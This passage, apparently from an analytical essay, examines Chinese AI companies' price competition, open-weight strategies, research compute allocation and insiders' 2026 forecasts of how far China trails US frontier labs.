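Price competition rewards cheap models more than new ones. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek made its 75% price cut on V4-Pro permanent. David Lin adds that more than 30 provincial governments finance competing AI companies, so even state funding isn't coordinated under one plan.

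DeepSeek may still have money left for research despite its low prices. 李 and 温 quote Liang as saying that the company sets prices to recover its equipment costs in ten months and makes a sixfold return, which would fit hardware that lasts about five years. He also said raising prices by half, or even doubling them, would hardly reduce demand. If so, DeepSeek could earn much more from its existing customers. He believes releasing its models openly loses the company little revenue, because outside companies hosting them can't match its costs.

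Other developers have different motives for releasing their weights. Lambert sees releasing weights as a practical way for followers to gain attention and customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, reports that Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, says Americans misunderstand the profit motive behind Chinese AI companies. Government priorities may not favour work at the frontier either. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than pursue artificial general intelligence. Liang says artificial general intelligence is DeepSeek's only goal, which makes his company unusual.

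The most useful figure would be the share of compute that a company spends on problems nobody has solved. Lin Junyang said that meeting existing commitments used up the vast majority of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount into next-generation research. Z.ai's accounts suggest heavy spending on experiments, but they don't separate refining known methods from searching for new ones. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly spend about half their time on projects they choose, though that doesn't guarantee them chips.

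Yao thinks the main obstacle is a preference for safe problems. Chinese teams tackle pre-training confidently because others have proved that it works, but few want to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where success is uncertain. He attributes this partly to Chinese companies having started later, which has given them less time to build up shared understanding. He credits DeepSeek with caring less than others about benchmark rankings.

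### What insiders expect

At the Beijing meeting, the moderator asked how likely it was that the leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese. The table lists the answers alongside later forecasts.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January | Lin Junyang, Alibaba | 20% |
| January | Yao Shunyu, Tencent | "Quite high", without a number |
| January | Tang Jie, founder of Z.ai | Gave no probability; said the gap with the United States might be widening |
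| May | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | 12 to 18 months behind; aims for six or even three |
| June | Tang Jie | A Chinese model at the level of Claude Fable 5 before 2027 |

Reports of the same remarks differ. Liu, in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, reports that Lin Junyang put the chance below 20%, while ChinaTalk's transcript shows him choosing 20% and calling it very optimistic. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives Liang's range as six to 18 months.

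Tang's January remark is credible partly because it went against his interest, since Z.ai had just listed its shares. He pointed out that American companies keep their best models closed, so success among open models can make Chinese developers feel further ahead than they are. By June he sounded more confident. Morales (2026), in *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk*, reports that when Musk predicted Chinese developers would have a model of Fable 5's class in early 2027, Tang replied that it would not take that long. A month later, K3 came within three points of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index.

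Tang's two statements are compatible, because matching a model that Anthropic has already released is still following. Liang's target of a three-month lag is also a plan to follow. He was asking investors for money, which gave him a reason to blame the gap on computing power. Lambert, who was not raising funds for a Chinese laboratory, expected the recognised gap to grow to between six months and a year over the following year.

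Lin Junyang said a Chinese company could get ahead by designing its next model and chip together. In 2021, Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still be Transformers in three years, which was how long it needed to produce a chip. He couldn't say, and the two teams barely understood each other. Models were still Transformers three years later, and he regrets not having pushed the chip team harder.
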